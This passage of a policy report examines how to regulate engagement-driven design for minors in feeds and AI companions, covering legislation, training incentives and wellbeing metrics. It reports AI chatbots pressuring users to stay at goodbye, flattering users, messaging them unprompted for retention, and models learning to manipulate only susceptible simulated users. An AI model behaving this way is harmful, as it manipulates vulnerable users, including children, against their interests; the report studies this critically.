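| Two-hour cap | 40 + 100 + 120 = 260 | 44 + 110 + 120 = 274 | 14 |

With the cap, the change adds 14 minutes instead of 32, so the incentive to make it is less than half as strong. The settlement's payments do not weaken that incentive if their size does not depend on how long minors use the product, because a company that owes a fixed sum still earns more from every extra minute.

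But the 14 minutes come entirely from the lighter users. Under a cap, the company can gain the most by turning a 40-minute user into a 100-minute user, and streaks and notifications are good ways to do that. A lower cap would leave less room for this, but it would also take more time away from teenagers who use the product well, such as a boy who edits videos with friends or a girl whose only support group is online.

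This is the best argument for combining a cap with the other rules. A ban on streaks and prompts protects teenagers who stay below the limit, and a ban on engagement targets addresses what the feed shows them. The cap, set at whatever level the legislature is willing to defend, then matters mainly for the heaviest users. A company that cannot get more minutes from a teenager can still earn more from each minute by showing more advertisements or selling more items in a game, so a regulator should track both from the day the cap takes effect.

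## Writing the rule for chatbots and AI companions

Rules on feeds govern how a company chooses from existing posts. A chatbot instead writes a new reply to each message, so a law like California's AB 1709, which covers software that selects or orders user-generated media, does not apply to it.

An inspector also cannot leave out the forbidden signals and see what changes, the way the model clause for feeds allows. If a company has trained a chatbot on conversation length, the effect is spread across billions of numbers in the chatbot's model, and nobody can remove it without retraining. A chatbot also has no neutral equivalent of the chronological feed to fall back on.

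The commercial motive is at least as strong. The European Policy Centre's *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* argues that a company running an advertising-funded chatbot profits from emotional dependency, which makes users less likely to switch to a rival, and from extreme agreeableness, which keeps them talking. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) adds that a company that voluntarily makes its companion less addictive loses users to competitors that don't.

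### How an engagement target gets into a chatbot

**Training on ratings.** After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by rewarding replies that score well. Some scores come from users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings are explicit signals, but training on them can still teach a model to flatter users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that praised almost anything users wrote, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said that May that it had added a reward based on these ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

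**Training on conversation length.** In 2023, Robert Irvine and colleagues at Chai Research, which runs a companion app, publicly described how they made their chatbot's conversations longer. They trained a second model to predict which replies would keep people talking. The chatbot then drafted several replies and sent the one that the second model scored highest. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%.

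OpenAI also said its A/B tests of the April update had looked good, while some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in the test were more likely to return to that version daily. Choosing between versions can therefore raise engagement on its own, as it can with feeds.

**System instructions** are text that the company places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. An instruction to end each reply with a question would lengthen conversations without any training of the model, and staff could add it in a minute. On many companion apps, users write the instructions for characters themselves, so a girlfriend character who is jealous and hates goodbyes may have been written by another teenager.

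**Memory.** A chatbot that remembers a user's exam, dog and quarrel with a friend is more useful, and it is harder to leave because the user would have to tell a rival chatbot everything again.

Business Insider reported in July 2025 that Meta was training chatbots to message users first. According to documents the publication saw, a bot could follow up within 14 days if the user had sent it at least five messages, and one purpose of these follow-ups was to improve retention. Such a message works like an app notification, except that it seems to come from someone who missed the user.

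### Guilt at parting

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when users say goodbye. Users did so in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three data sets, and in more than half of the longest ones. A company can therefore often detect when someone wants to leave.

The researchers then tested six companion apps. Another language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages and said goodbye. They did this 200 times per app and classified the replies to the goodbye by hand. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay, for example by suggesting that the companion would suffer. The rate ranged from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies, so a companion can be built without them. Flourish is designed for wellbeing and run by a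 public benefit corporation.

De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults, with an average age of 42, chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Those who received a plain farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. Those whose companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.60 messages. Those who received a needy reply ("I exist solely for you") stayed 42 seconds. Curiosity and anger explained the extra time, but enjoyment did not. About three quarters of the people who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to leave.

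The app tests cannot show whether anyone at these companies wrote the manipulative replies on purpose. Nobody needs to. Suppose a model ends 99% of conversations with a plain farewell and 1% with "one more thing", because it has seen both in human writing. The developer now rewards it for each further message the user sends. In a standard form of this training, the model's ideal behaviour follows the rule

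new share ∝ old share × e^(r/β)

where r is the average reward for a type of reply and β is how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. With the rewards from the experiment, 0.23 and 3.60 messages, the results are as follows.

| Hold on earlier behaviour (β) | Share of "one more thing" before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (2) | 1% | 5% |
| Medium (1) | 1% | 23% |
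| Weak (0.5) | 1% | 90% |

The developer never mentioned goodbyes. The training found a rare habit that pays and made it common.

The effects of real training are harder to predict, as Chai's result shows. Chai had published its method for lengthening conversations, yet its app had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five, perhaps because its models had changed by 2025 or had learned other ways to keep people using the app.

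Training on user ratings can produce flattery in the same way. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate them into giving good ratings. When only 2% of simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else. If real systems do the same, a regulator who tests a chatbot with an average teenager's messages may miss the manipulation.

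In experiments with about 1,600 adults, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that people reward flattery. Participants rated a chatbot that took their side as better and more trustworthy, and were more willing to use it again. Talking to it also made them less willing to repair the conflict they had asked about.

### Evidence on dependence, and on minors

Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI (2025) ran the largest randomised trial of chatbot use and loneliness. They asked 981 American adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

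These differences had little effect overall. People who used the chatbot longest ended the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how long to chat, so this finding is a correlation, and lonely people may simply chat more. The trial also did not compare a chatbot trained for engagement with one that was not, which would be the most useful comparison for a rule-maker.

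There is less research on minors. Pilyoung Kim and colleagues (2025) showed 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 two versions of a chat about an everyday social problem. In one, the chatbot spoke like a friend who would always be there. In the other, it made clear that it was software. The children more often preferred the friend-like version, although they considered both about equally helpful. Those who preferred it had worse relationships with family and peers and more stress and anxiety. The children only read the chats, so the study did not measure dependence over time. But a company that trained on their preferences would make its chatbot more like a friend without making it more helpful, and the preferences of the most vulnerable children would contribute most to that change.

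*What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a June 2026 YouGov survey of 970 French minors aged 11 to 17. Among users of AI companions, 59% said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% for general chatbots. Half of regular companion users had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all the teenagers surveyed. Galissaire notes that the second finding is only a correlation and that wanting to spend less time on something is not an addiction.

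### What developers say they aim for

In August 2025, OpenAI published a statement of what it optimises ChatGPT for. It said that it did not measure success by time spent and cared more about whether people had done what they came for, but that it did pay attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful. In October 2025, according to the New York Times, the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

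Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friend improves their lives. This standard for a chatbot's conduct is stricter than most laws, but it doesn't include anything a regulator could count.

The protections for minors are more concrete. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents switch off memory and set quiet hours. In December, it published principles for 13- to 17-year-olds, under which its model should encourage offline relationships. Its teen accounts, introduced in August 2026, bar romantic chats and any suggestion that the chatbot has personal feelings for the user, according to *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s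 in November 2025. In January 2026, Meta said it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. Anthropic's consumer terms require users to be at least 18.

These documents mostly describe how a chatbot should behave. They do not list the measures a company uses to decide which version to release, and a company can revise any of these documents when competition gets harder.

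### What the laws restrict

| Rule | What it restricts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | Designs likely to create emotional dependency; memory of earlier chats | Proposed on 17 September 2026 |
| California, SB 243 | Mainly requires disclosures, break reminders and a suicide protocol | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Listed manipulative techniques towards minors | Passed in 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
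| China's measures on human-like AI | Virtual companions and romantic partners for minors | In force since 15 July 2026 |

**The EU.** Article 14 would apply to AI companions and general chatbots that minors can access. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) sets out its main duties. Providers must avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" and must not, by default, reuse what a minor said in earlier conversations. They must assess the risks before release, and all but small providers must also monitor them afterwards. A chatbot inside a social network or game must not switch itself on or appear prominently.

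Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors (Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*). The text is milder, because it targets dependency and leaves companionship legal. A provider then has to predict when companionship will turn into dependency, and the answer may differ between a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (December 2026) supported Article 14 but asked for protections that are clearly defined and independently verified. The goodbye test would be a good start, because it costs little to run and results of 59% and zero are easy to tell apart.

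Roeingh also points out that Article 14 does not expressly mention training. A company could ban the word "friend", delete all memories and still reward its model during training for every extra message.

**California.** Early drafts of SB 243 came closer to banning an engagement target. They would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep a companion chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals and from encouraging more engagement, usage or responses. Legislators removed this wording before the bill passed in autumn 2025. A Fudan University study of the California and New York laws calls this sort of change "subtractive revision" and attributes it to bargaining with the industry.

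The deleted words had faults. A chatbot's replies vary by chance, so a good one is always to some extent an unpredictable reward, and a tutor who suggests another exercise is encouraging usage. But the final text replaced them with very little. An operator must remind users it knows to be minors that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The reminder is required at least every three hours of continuing use, so a girl who talks to a companion for 40 minutes every night will never see it.

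**Washington and other states.** Washington's HB 2225 lists specific techniques. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from, among other things, prompting minors to return for emotional support, praising them excessively to prolong use, or simulating loneliness or guilt when they want to leave. The list covers the behaviour that De Freitas and colleagues found, and a prosecutor can prove a breach from a transcript. It covers "one more thing" less clearly because that line expresses no distress, although the line held people longest in the experiment. Public Citizen's *Model State Law* similarly bans "companionship nudging", defined as prompting a user to return for support or companionship. Oregon passed a comparable law in 2026 that takes effect on the same date as Washington's.

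China's draft rules of December 2025 forbade providers to make addiction, or the replacement of social contact, a design goal. Because this provision bans an aim, a breach would be as hard to prove as it is with feeds. The final measures have, since 15 July, banned operators outright from offering minors virtual companions or romantic partners, Malay Mail (2026) reports.

In April 2026, U.S. senators introduced the CHATBOT Act, which focuses on parental controls (eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*). The U.S. Senate's *Safeguarding AI Features to Ensure Kids' Informed Digital Safety Act* (2026) followed in June and would require safety by design and independent audits. In July, two House Democrats proposed requiring developers to regularly assess the risk of emotional dependence (Whitford, 2026). Some children's AI bills had cleared an early stage in the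 Senate by October, but Huamani and Ortutay judged all of them still far from becoming law.

Laws that cover only "companions" also miss ordinary chatbots that people use for companionship. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) finds no meaningful policy distinction between the two, because the risks come from the same technology and design. The French survey supports this, since 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who use generative AI said they confide in it. The UK government plans to keep romantic companion chatbots from under-18s and, according to Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality*, to restrict "similar intimate functionalities" on other chatbots. The second restriction matters more, because most teenagers can find a chatbot to confide in without using a romance app.

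Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank ITIF, argues against most of this. The report counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and warns that a patchwork of state laws would burden companies without protecting children. It advises lawmakers not to regulate time or "scapegoat sycophancy", and to rely more on parental controls. These controls suit families with different views, but they require parents to know what their children are doing. In the French survey, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general chatbots at least weekly, while parents put the figure at 26%.

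### The memory dilemma

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday night that he has thought about killing himself, and on Tuesday asks it where he can be alone for a few hours. The chatbot has reason to ask how he is and point him to help only if it has access to Monday's conversation, because Tuesday's question on its own looks like an ordinary request for a quiet place, such as a park.

The same memory makes the chatbot feel like someone who knows him, so he is more likely to confide in it than in a person. Article 14 therefore limits memory but allows an exception where safety requires it. The exception is right, but it could become very wide. A company might use it to keep every conversation, claiming that it can't otherwise recognise a change of mood.

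A narrower design separates memory used for safety from memory used for engagement. When a minor mentions suicide or abuse, the system stores a short safety note, apart from the chat history, with the date and type of concern. It does not keep unrelated details, such as a pet, an exam or a favourite song. The chatbot uses the note to reply more cautiously and suggest sources of help sooner, but may not use it for small talk or to invite the minor back. The system deletes the note after a fixed period, such as 90 days, unless the concern recurs.

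It has drawbacks. Software will misread jokes and song lyrics, and a teenager who knows that the system keeps such notes may say less. Notes about suicidal thoughts are among the most sensitive records a company could hold, so the law should forbid any other use of them.

Remembering a user's warning signs is also useless unless it leads to action. In a lawsuit filed in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

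Article 14 has another gap. Its limit applies to information from previous interactions, but many companion apps keep one continuous thread with each character. If a provider can treat that thread as a single conversation, the limit never applies. The article should define when a conversation ends, for example after six hours without a message. That would also help safety. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

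### A clause on training and selection

The following draft applies the ban on engagement targets to chatbots.

1. This clause applies to every chatbot that a provider offers to minors.
2. The provider must not count longer or more frequent use by anyone in the chatbot's favour when it trains the chatbot, chooses between versions or writes its instructions.
3. "Use" includes minutes, messages, replies after a goodbye, return visits and subscription renewals.
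4. The provider may train on users' ratings only if it tests each new version for flattery and for pressure to stay, and does not release a version that does worse than the last.
5. When a minor wants to end a conversation, the chatbot must let it end, unless there are signs that the minor is in danger.
6. The provider must not message a minor to restart a conversation, unless the minor, a parent or a teacher has asked for a reminder.
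7. The provider may measure use to find faults and to detect compulsive use.

Chai's method would break paragraph 2. The April 2025 ChatGPT update would have failed under paragraph 4, or at least run into difficulty, because OpenAI admitted that none of the tests it used to decide on the release checked for flattery. "One more thing" breaks paragraph 5 even though it doesn't appeal to guilt.

Including the words "by anyone" would place a heavy burden on developers. They usually train one model for everybody, so a company that rewarded its model for adults' return visits could not offer that model to teenagers. It would have to give up the target or train a separate model for minors. Without those words, though, the company could use what it learned from adults to keep minors coming back, as it could with feeds.

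Homework is the hardest case. Huamani and Ortutay quote Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who says that limits on hours are harder to justify for AI than for social media because teenagers also use AI for tutoring. Pupils use a good tutor often, and a pupil may come back because the last lesson helped. Suppose a company tests three versions of a maths tutor. The numbers are invented.

| Version | Visits per week | Minutes per visit | Minutes per week | Later test score, without the chatbot |
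|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer | 2 | 10 | 20 | 55 |
| Gives hints | 3 | 15 | 45 | 68 |
| Gives hints, flatters and chats | 5 | 14 | 70 | 66 |

The clause lets the company release the second version because pupils learn most from it, even though they spend more than twice as long on it as on the first. The company may not choose the third version on the grounds that pupils use it most.

That works only if the company can measure learning, which takes longer than counting visits. Quicker measures, such as correct answers during practice, can mislead. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised maths. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints raised practice scores even more and largely avoided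 the harm to exam results. Large developers can run tests with schools, but a small one may have little data besides its visitor numbers, so the clause would hurt small developers most.

Exempting educational products would not solve this, because a company can market any companion as a study buddy, and minors use the same general chatbot for homework and for confiding in. A narrower exception would let a company count return visits once a version has been shown to improve learning. In the example, the second and third versions both beat the first on the test, so both would qualify. The company could then choose between them by return visits, and would release the version that flatters users.

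## Choosing wellbeing measures to set against engagement

A company can judge a maths-tutoring app by how pupils do in a later exam, but there is no such test for a video feed, a game or an AI companion. If a law stops the company from counting minutes and visits in a product's favour, its staff need another way to tell a good version from a bad one. Where engagement targets stay legal, something has to counterbalance them. Wellbeing measures can serve both purposes, but the ones that are easiest to collect are only loosely connected to harm, and those closest to harm are slow to collect and involve sensitive information.

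### Six candidate measures

| Measure | What it captures | Validity in adolescents | Cost | Privacy | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Worth your time" survey | Whether the user valued one post | Poor for those who seek out harmful posts | Low per question, but few people answer | Low risk for most posts | Ask mainly after popular posts |
| Regret survey | Time the user wishes they had spent differently | Plausible, but little tested | Low per question, but few people answer | Some risk | Ask when users are in a good mood |
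| Reported bad experiences | Bullying, unwanted contact, upsetting posts | Good for specific, recent events | Moderate | High risk, since answers may describe abuse | Define the experiences narrowly |
| Night-time use | Probable loss of sleep | Good, if the hours depend on age | Very low | Little new data | Push use to just before the cut-off |
| Failed attempts to stop | Loss of control | Good within a tested scale, uncertain alone | Low | Some risk | Hide the tools for stopping |
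| Clinical scale | Signs of problematic use in general | Best tested | High | High risk, close to health data | Survey mostly light users |

Facebook and Instagram have asked users whether a particular post was worth their time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that five of the seven platforms at an industry workshop already used surveys about single items. Participants said it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, because "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube has used a scale with four grades of praise, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding", and only one negative option. A deeper problem with minors is that a girl with an eating disorder may sincerely answer that a dieting video was worth her time.

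A regret survey covers the whole visit, with questions such as whether the user stayed longer than they wanted to. It can therefore detect when a user regrets spending an evening on videos that were each harmless. Teenagers give critical answers to such questions, as users of AI companions did in the French survey, but it is harder to know whether a 13-year-old is reporting her own judgement or repeating her parents' complaints.

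Questions about bad experiences work best when they cover specific events in a short period. In its TRIPS survey, Meta asked Facebook and Instagram users what they had encountered in the past seven days, including bullying and nudity. Béjar told the US Senate in 2023 about another internal survey, in which 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Such surveys can pick up harassment that software misses because the software lacks information about the history between two people. They are less useful for measuring overuse, since a boy who scrolls until 2 a.m. may have nothing unpleasant to report.

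Night-time use is the only one of the six measures that can be collected without asking users questions. In 2023 Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, published phone logs from about 200 young people aged 11 to 17, and 59% had used their phones between midnight and 5 a.m. on school nights. A teenager who is using an app at 3 a.m. is not asleep, so the link to harm is fairly direct. But an app's recorded night-time use can also fall because teenagers have moved to another app or registered as adults.

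A company can measure failed attempts to stop by asking minors about them or by counting in its logs how often minors override a time limit they set or reinstall an app they deleted. Logs alone would miss most cases, because hardly any teenagers turned on Instagram's features against excessive use, and most who wanted to stop had to rely on willpower. A company that removed its time-limit tool would also record no overrides, even if minors were still failing to stop.

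Clinical scales combine several such signs. The Social Media Disorder Scale, which Regina van den Eijnden and colleagues published in 2016, has nine yes-or-no questions about the past year. One asks whether the teenager has tried to spend less time on social media and failed. The World Health Organization surveyed nearly 280,000 young people aged 11, 13 and 15, mostly in Europe, and reported in 2024 that 11% of adolescents showed signs of problematic use on this scale, up from 7% in 2018. The scale asks about social media in general, so a company can blame its rivals for a bad result. Its questions also cover a whole year, which makes them little use for judging a change released last week.

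A company can also rate the content instead of asking users, as Deng and colleagues did with their score for a video's depth. This is cheap and private, but it doesn't measure how the video affects the viewer, so a thorough explanation of black holes would score just as well even if it kept a child awake until 3 a.m.

Regret and night-time use are the best pair of measures to check in product tests under a rule on engagement targets. Both concern overuse directly. Night-time use doesn't depend on what teenagers choose to report, and regret can capture overuse during the day. A clinical scale is better suited to an annual survey by an independent body, which can keep the answers from the companies. If a company learns which teenagers can't stop using its product, the rule should bar it from using that information for anything other than checking wellbeing.

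### Putting a price on wellbeing or setting a limit

Companies can put a measure into the ranking score, use it as a guardrail metric that can block a release, or report it to a regulator as an outcome. In the ranking score, the simplest form is a weighted sum:

score = t − λr

Here t is the predicted watch time in seconds, r is the predicted percentage chance that the user will regret watching, and λ is the number of seconds deducted for each percentage point of r.

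Raising λ favours videos that people regret less, but no value of λ rules a video out, because enough watch time can offset any chance of regret. Suppose λ is 3. A 40-second video with a 10% chance of regret scores 10, and a 90-second video with a 30% chance scores 0. If people watched the second video for 120 seconds, it would score 30 and rank first. A longer video ranks higher whenever its extra seconds exceed λ times the extra percentage points of regret.

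A guardrail sets a limit instead. Let ΔT be the change in minutes of use per day and ΔR the change in the share of users reporting regret, in percentage points. The two rules for releasing a change are then

weighted sum: release if ΔT − λΔR > 0

guardrail: release if ΔT > 0 and ΔR ≤ δ

where δ is the largest rise in regret that the rule tolerates. The table applies both to four invented changes, with λ = 4 and δ = 0.5.

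| Change | ΔT | ΔR | Weighted sum | Decision by weighted sum | Decision with guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster loading | +1 | 0 | +1 | Release | Release |
| Longer autoplay queue | +3 | +1 | −1 | Reject | Reject |
| More cliffhangers | +6 | +1 | +2 | Release | Reject |
| A stopping point after 20 minutes | −3 | −2 | +5 | Release | Reject |

The autoplay queue and the cliffhangers do the same damage, but under the weighted sum the cliffhangers add enough extra minutes to offset it. With the guardrail, even sixty extra minutes would not offset that damage.

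The last row shows a weakness of guardrails. The stopping point reduces regret more than any other change and is well within the limit, but the company rejects it because use falls. A guardrail prevents some harm but doesn't reward improvement. It therefore works best alongside a ban on counting engagement, which removes the condition ΔT > 0 and lets staff choose the stopping point because it reduces regret.

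Many small changes can also add up to a large harm without breaching the guardrail. Forty changes that each raise regret by 0.1 points would together raise it by 4 points, though none would reach the limit of 0.5. The rule needs a second limit on the total increase for the year, which a company can measure with a holdout group that gets none of the changes.

A company could also apply a limit to each recommendation. Uğurel and Yabe propose that a system should recommend something only if the expected regret, compared with the best option available to that person, stays below a tolerance. If nothing qualifies, the system recommends nothing, which in a video feed would mean the feed ends.

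They tested the idea on simulated car trips, and it would be difficult to apply to feeds. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, one platform said its predictions of survey answers typically correlated at about 0.2 with the real answers. Such a model explains only about 4% of the variation, so a limit on each video's predicted answers would remove many videos that people like and let through many they regret. A guardrail based on real survey answers from a release test does not depend on these predictions.

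### How many answers a test needs

Suppose 20.0% of a feed's teenage users report regret, and a proposed change would raise the figure to 20.5%. Among 10 million teenagers, that is another 50,000 who wish they had spent their time differently. The usual approximation for the number of answers needed in each group of an A/B test is

n ≈ 16p(1−p) / d²

where p is the starting share and d is the rise to be detected. The factor 16 gives a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. In this case n is 16 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.005², or about 102,000 answers per group. If 2% of users respond, the company has to ask about 5.1 million users in each group, and few services have ten million minors in one country.

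Session length, by contrast, is recorded for every user. If the standard deviation of daily use across users is 40 minutes, 5.1 million users per group are enough to detect a change of about 4 seconds a day.

An effect as small as half a point is realistic to look for. In 2018 Facebook overhauled its feed to favour "meaningful social interactions". According to Cunningham and colleagues, this raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing compared with a six-month holdout. Hiding like counts on Instagram reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but did not affect general wellbeing either. Specific questions are more likely to detect a change than general ones, so life satisfaction would make a poor guardrail.

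These numbers help explain why engagement metrics tend to prevail in internal arguments. Suppose one team at a release meeting shows that time spent rose by 0.8%, with a tiny margin of error. Another team, with 10,000 survey answers per group, shows that regret rose by 0.4 points, give or take 1.1. The second result looks like noise next to the first, so the change can go ahead even if everyone at the meeting cares about teenagers. A 2020 Facebook document described sentiment metrics as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

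A guardrail can make this worse if it blocks a change only when regret rises by a statistically significant amount, because the company then benefits from surveying few people. With 10,000 answers per group, a test would miss a true rise of half a percentage point about six times in seven.

A better rule requires the company to show that any rise is smaller than the limit, meaning that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for ΔR is below δ. With a limit of half a point, a harmless change would pass about four times in five if each group gave 102,000 answers, but would usually fail with 10,000.

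Companies may want to use a model to estimate regret for users who never answered questions about it. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) warn about a similar practice in *Evaluating for the Long Term*. When companies estimate long-run effects from short-run data, the margins of error are often much too narrow because they leave out the chance that the model itself is wrong. A rule should therefore require real answers from users.

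### What smaller services can do

A service with 200,000 teenage users will never collect 102,000 answers per group, but it has other options.

It can look for larger effects. Detecting a rise in regret from 20% to 25% takes about 1,000 answers per group. If it pays a panel of teenagers, with their parents' consent, and half of them respond, it needs 2,000 people per group. This would miss subtle harm but catch a disastrous redesign.

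A holdout group that receives none of a year's changes can be used to test their combined effect. If 20 changes each add 0.1 points of regret, the holdout will differ from other users by 2 points, and detecting that takes about 6,400 answers per group. Asking the same teenagers before and after cuts that number by about half if their two answers have a correlation of 0.7.

Even a small service can track night-time use, because doing so doesn't require surveying users. To measure regret, a regulator could run one survey across many services so that each doesn't have to pay for its own. A service that still can't show that its autoplay is harmless can leave it off by default for minors, and the law could accept a set of such defaults in place of testing.

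### Effects that take months to appear

Most online experiments last two weeks or less. Sigerson and colleagues, who gathered the views of 26 experts from platforms and universities, report that a change in ranking can take around a month to produce half of its long-run effect on the number of daily active users. Effects on wellbeing may take even longer to appear.

Facebook's experiment with notifications is the best-known case of a result that reversed over time. The company sent some users only a few notifications, such as those it predicted they would rate 5 out of 5 in a survey. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post quoting the team's account, reports that these users' activity on Facebook fell at first and then slowly recovered. After a year, they were using Facebook more than the comparison group and were more satisfied. The team attributed this to people opening the app more often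 of their own accord when they were interrupted less.

Meta has also applied this lesson on Instagram. Meta (2022) reported that Instagram had sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement. *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (Meta, 2025) describes a later system that sends fewer notifications and gets higher engagement rates.

Low-quality content can increase engagement at first and reduce it later. Facebook removed some of its quality filters, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, and they saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than everyone else.

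Sigerson and colleagues think the long-term results of product tests rarely reverse the short-term ones, and that reversals are overrepresented in public because they make interesting stories. If so, the public examples don't show that what is good for users is generally good for business in the long run. A study of 200 tests at Netflix found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. Reversals were more common for changes to content quality, so tests of those changes in particular should run for longer.

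The notification experiment also does not show that the product became better for teenagers, because its main result was more use of Facebook. A rule should not accept long-term return to a product as evidence of wellbeing either, since it is still an engagement measure. In the Tech Policy Press interview *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement*, the researcher Jonathan Stray says there is a good argument that people who keep returning for months or years are getting something out of a product. That is probably true of many adults, but people also return out of habit or because their friends are there. In a 2023 study of American college students by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, the average user wanted to be paid to leave TikTok on their own, but would have paid to have everyone at their university leave together.

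### A sleep reminder that increased night-time use

A protective feature can become training data for the feed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it gave these videos a small ranking bonus between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The bonus ended for each user once a reminder appeared in their feed.

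Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group and 2% of the second received a reminder. During the campaign, use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher in the group with the bonus, and total use was 2.18% higher. The effect on total use faded after about six weeks, but night-time use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign.

The researchers think the system had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to determine whether they liked them. When those users watched the reminders to put the phone down, the system inferred an interest in celebrities and related entertainment. It then chose videos that appealed to them more, so the reminders unintentionally helped keep them watching.

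Several findings support this account. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the affected users' feeds contained relatively more videos about games, anime and sport, and fewer about news and books. The increases were largest in categories that celebrity fans already tended to watch. Time spent on live streams, which a different system selects, did not change. Use also did not change among people who never opened the app at night and so could not receive the bonus.

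However, the researchers inferred the learning from these patterns and did not observe it inside the software. They also cannot fully rule out that the celebrities acted as an advertisement for the platform. The size of the effect is another reason to replicate the study, because it implies that a single reminder nearly doubled night-time use among the people who saw one because of the bonus, although it replaced only about one of the 400 videos in an average day's feed. The researchers also measured only use and did not measure sleep or mood.

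If a regulator had asked the platform how many sleep reminders it had shown, the campaign would have looked like a success. A guardrail on night-time use would have exposed the problem within the first week. The result also supports banning minors' feeds from learning from implicit signals, because a feed that ignores watch time cannot learn from how long someone watches a reminder. If such signals remain legal, companies should at least exclude reactions to protective messages from the training data and keep measuring for two months after a campaign.

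### Holdouts and the "Better Feeds" proposals

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report from an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, contains the most developed proposal for making companies measure long-run effects. Platforms would always have a holdout experiment running, each lasting at least 12 months. Each year, the platform would freeze the product for a new group of users and compare them with everyone else. It would track how many people in each group were still active after 1, 6 and 12 months, survey their experiences, and measure harms and benefits such as changes in wellbeing. It would have to publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check the experiment. Changes that prevent immediate harm, such as a new safeguard against suicidal content, could still go to the frozen group.

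Moehring and colleagues propose that feeds for minors should by default have to serve "long-term user value", meaning what users want for themselves on reflection. A platform that knows too little about what minors want in this sense would have to give them a feed without personalisation. They intend this as an incentive for companies to do the research, since personalisation is valuable to companies and they would otherwise lose it for minors. Moehring and colleagues also want platforms to publish the metrics they use to judge the teams that build recommender systems, which would reveal any engagement targets set for those teams.

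The proposals have two gaps that matter for engagement targets. First, they allow retention, the share of users who stay active, to count as a sign of long-term value. A company could then get teenagers to return more often and report that as a benefit to them. For minors, a regulator should treat retention as background information and look to the surveys for evidence of benefit.

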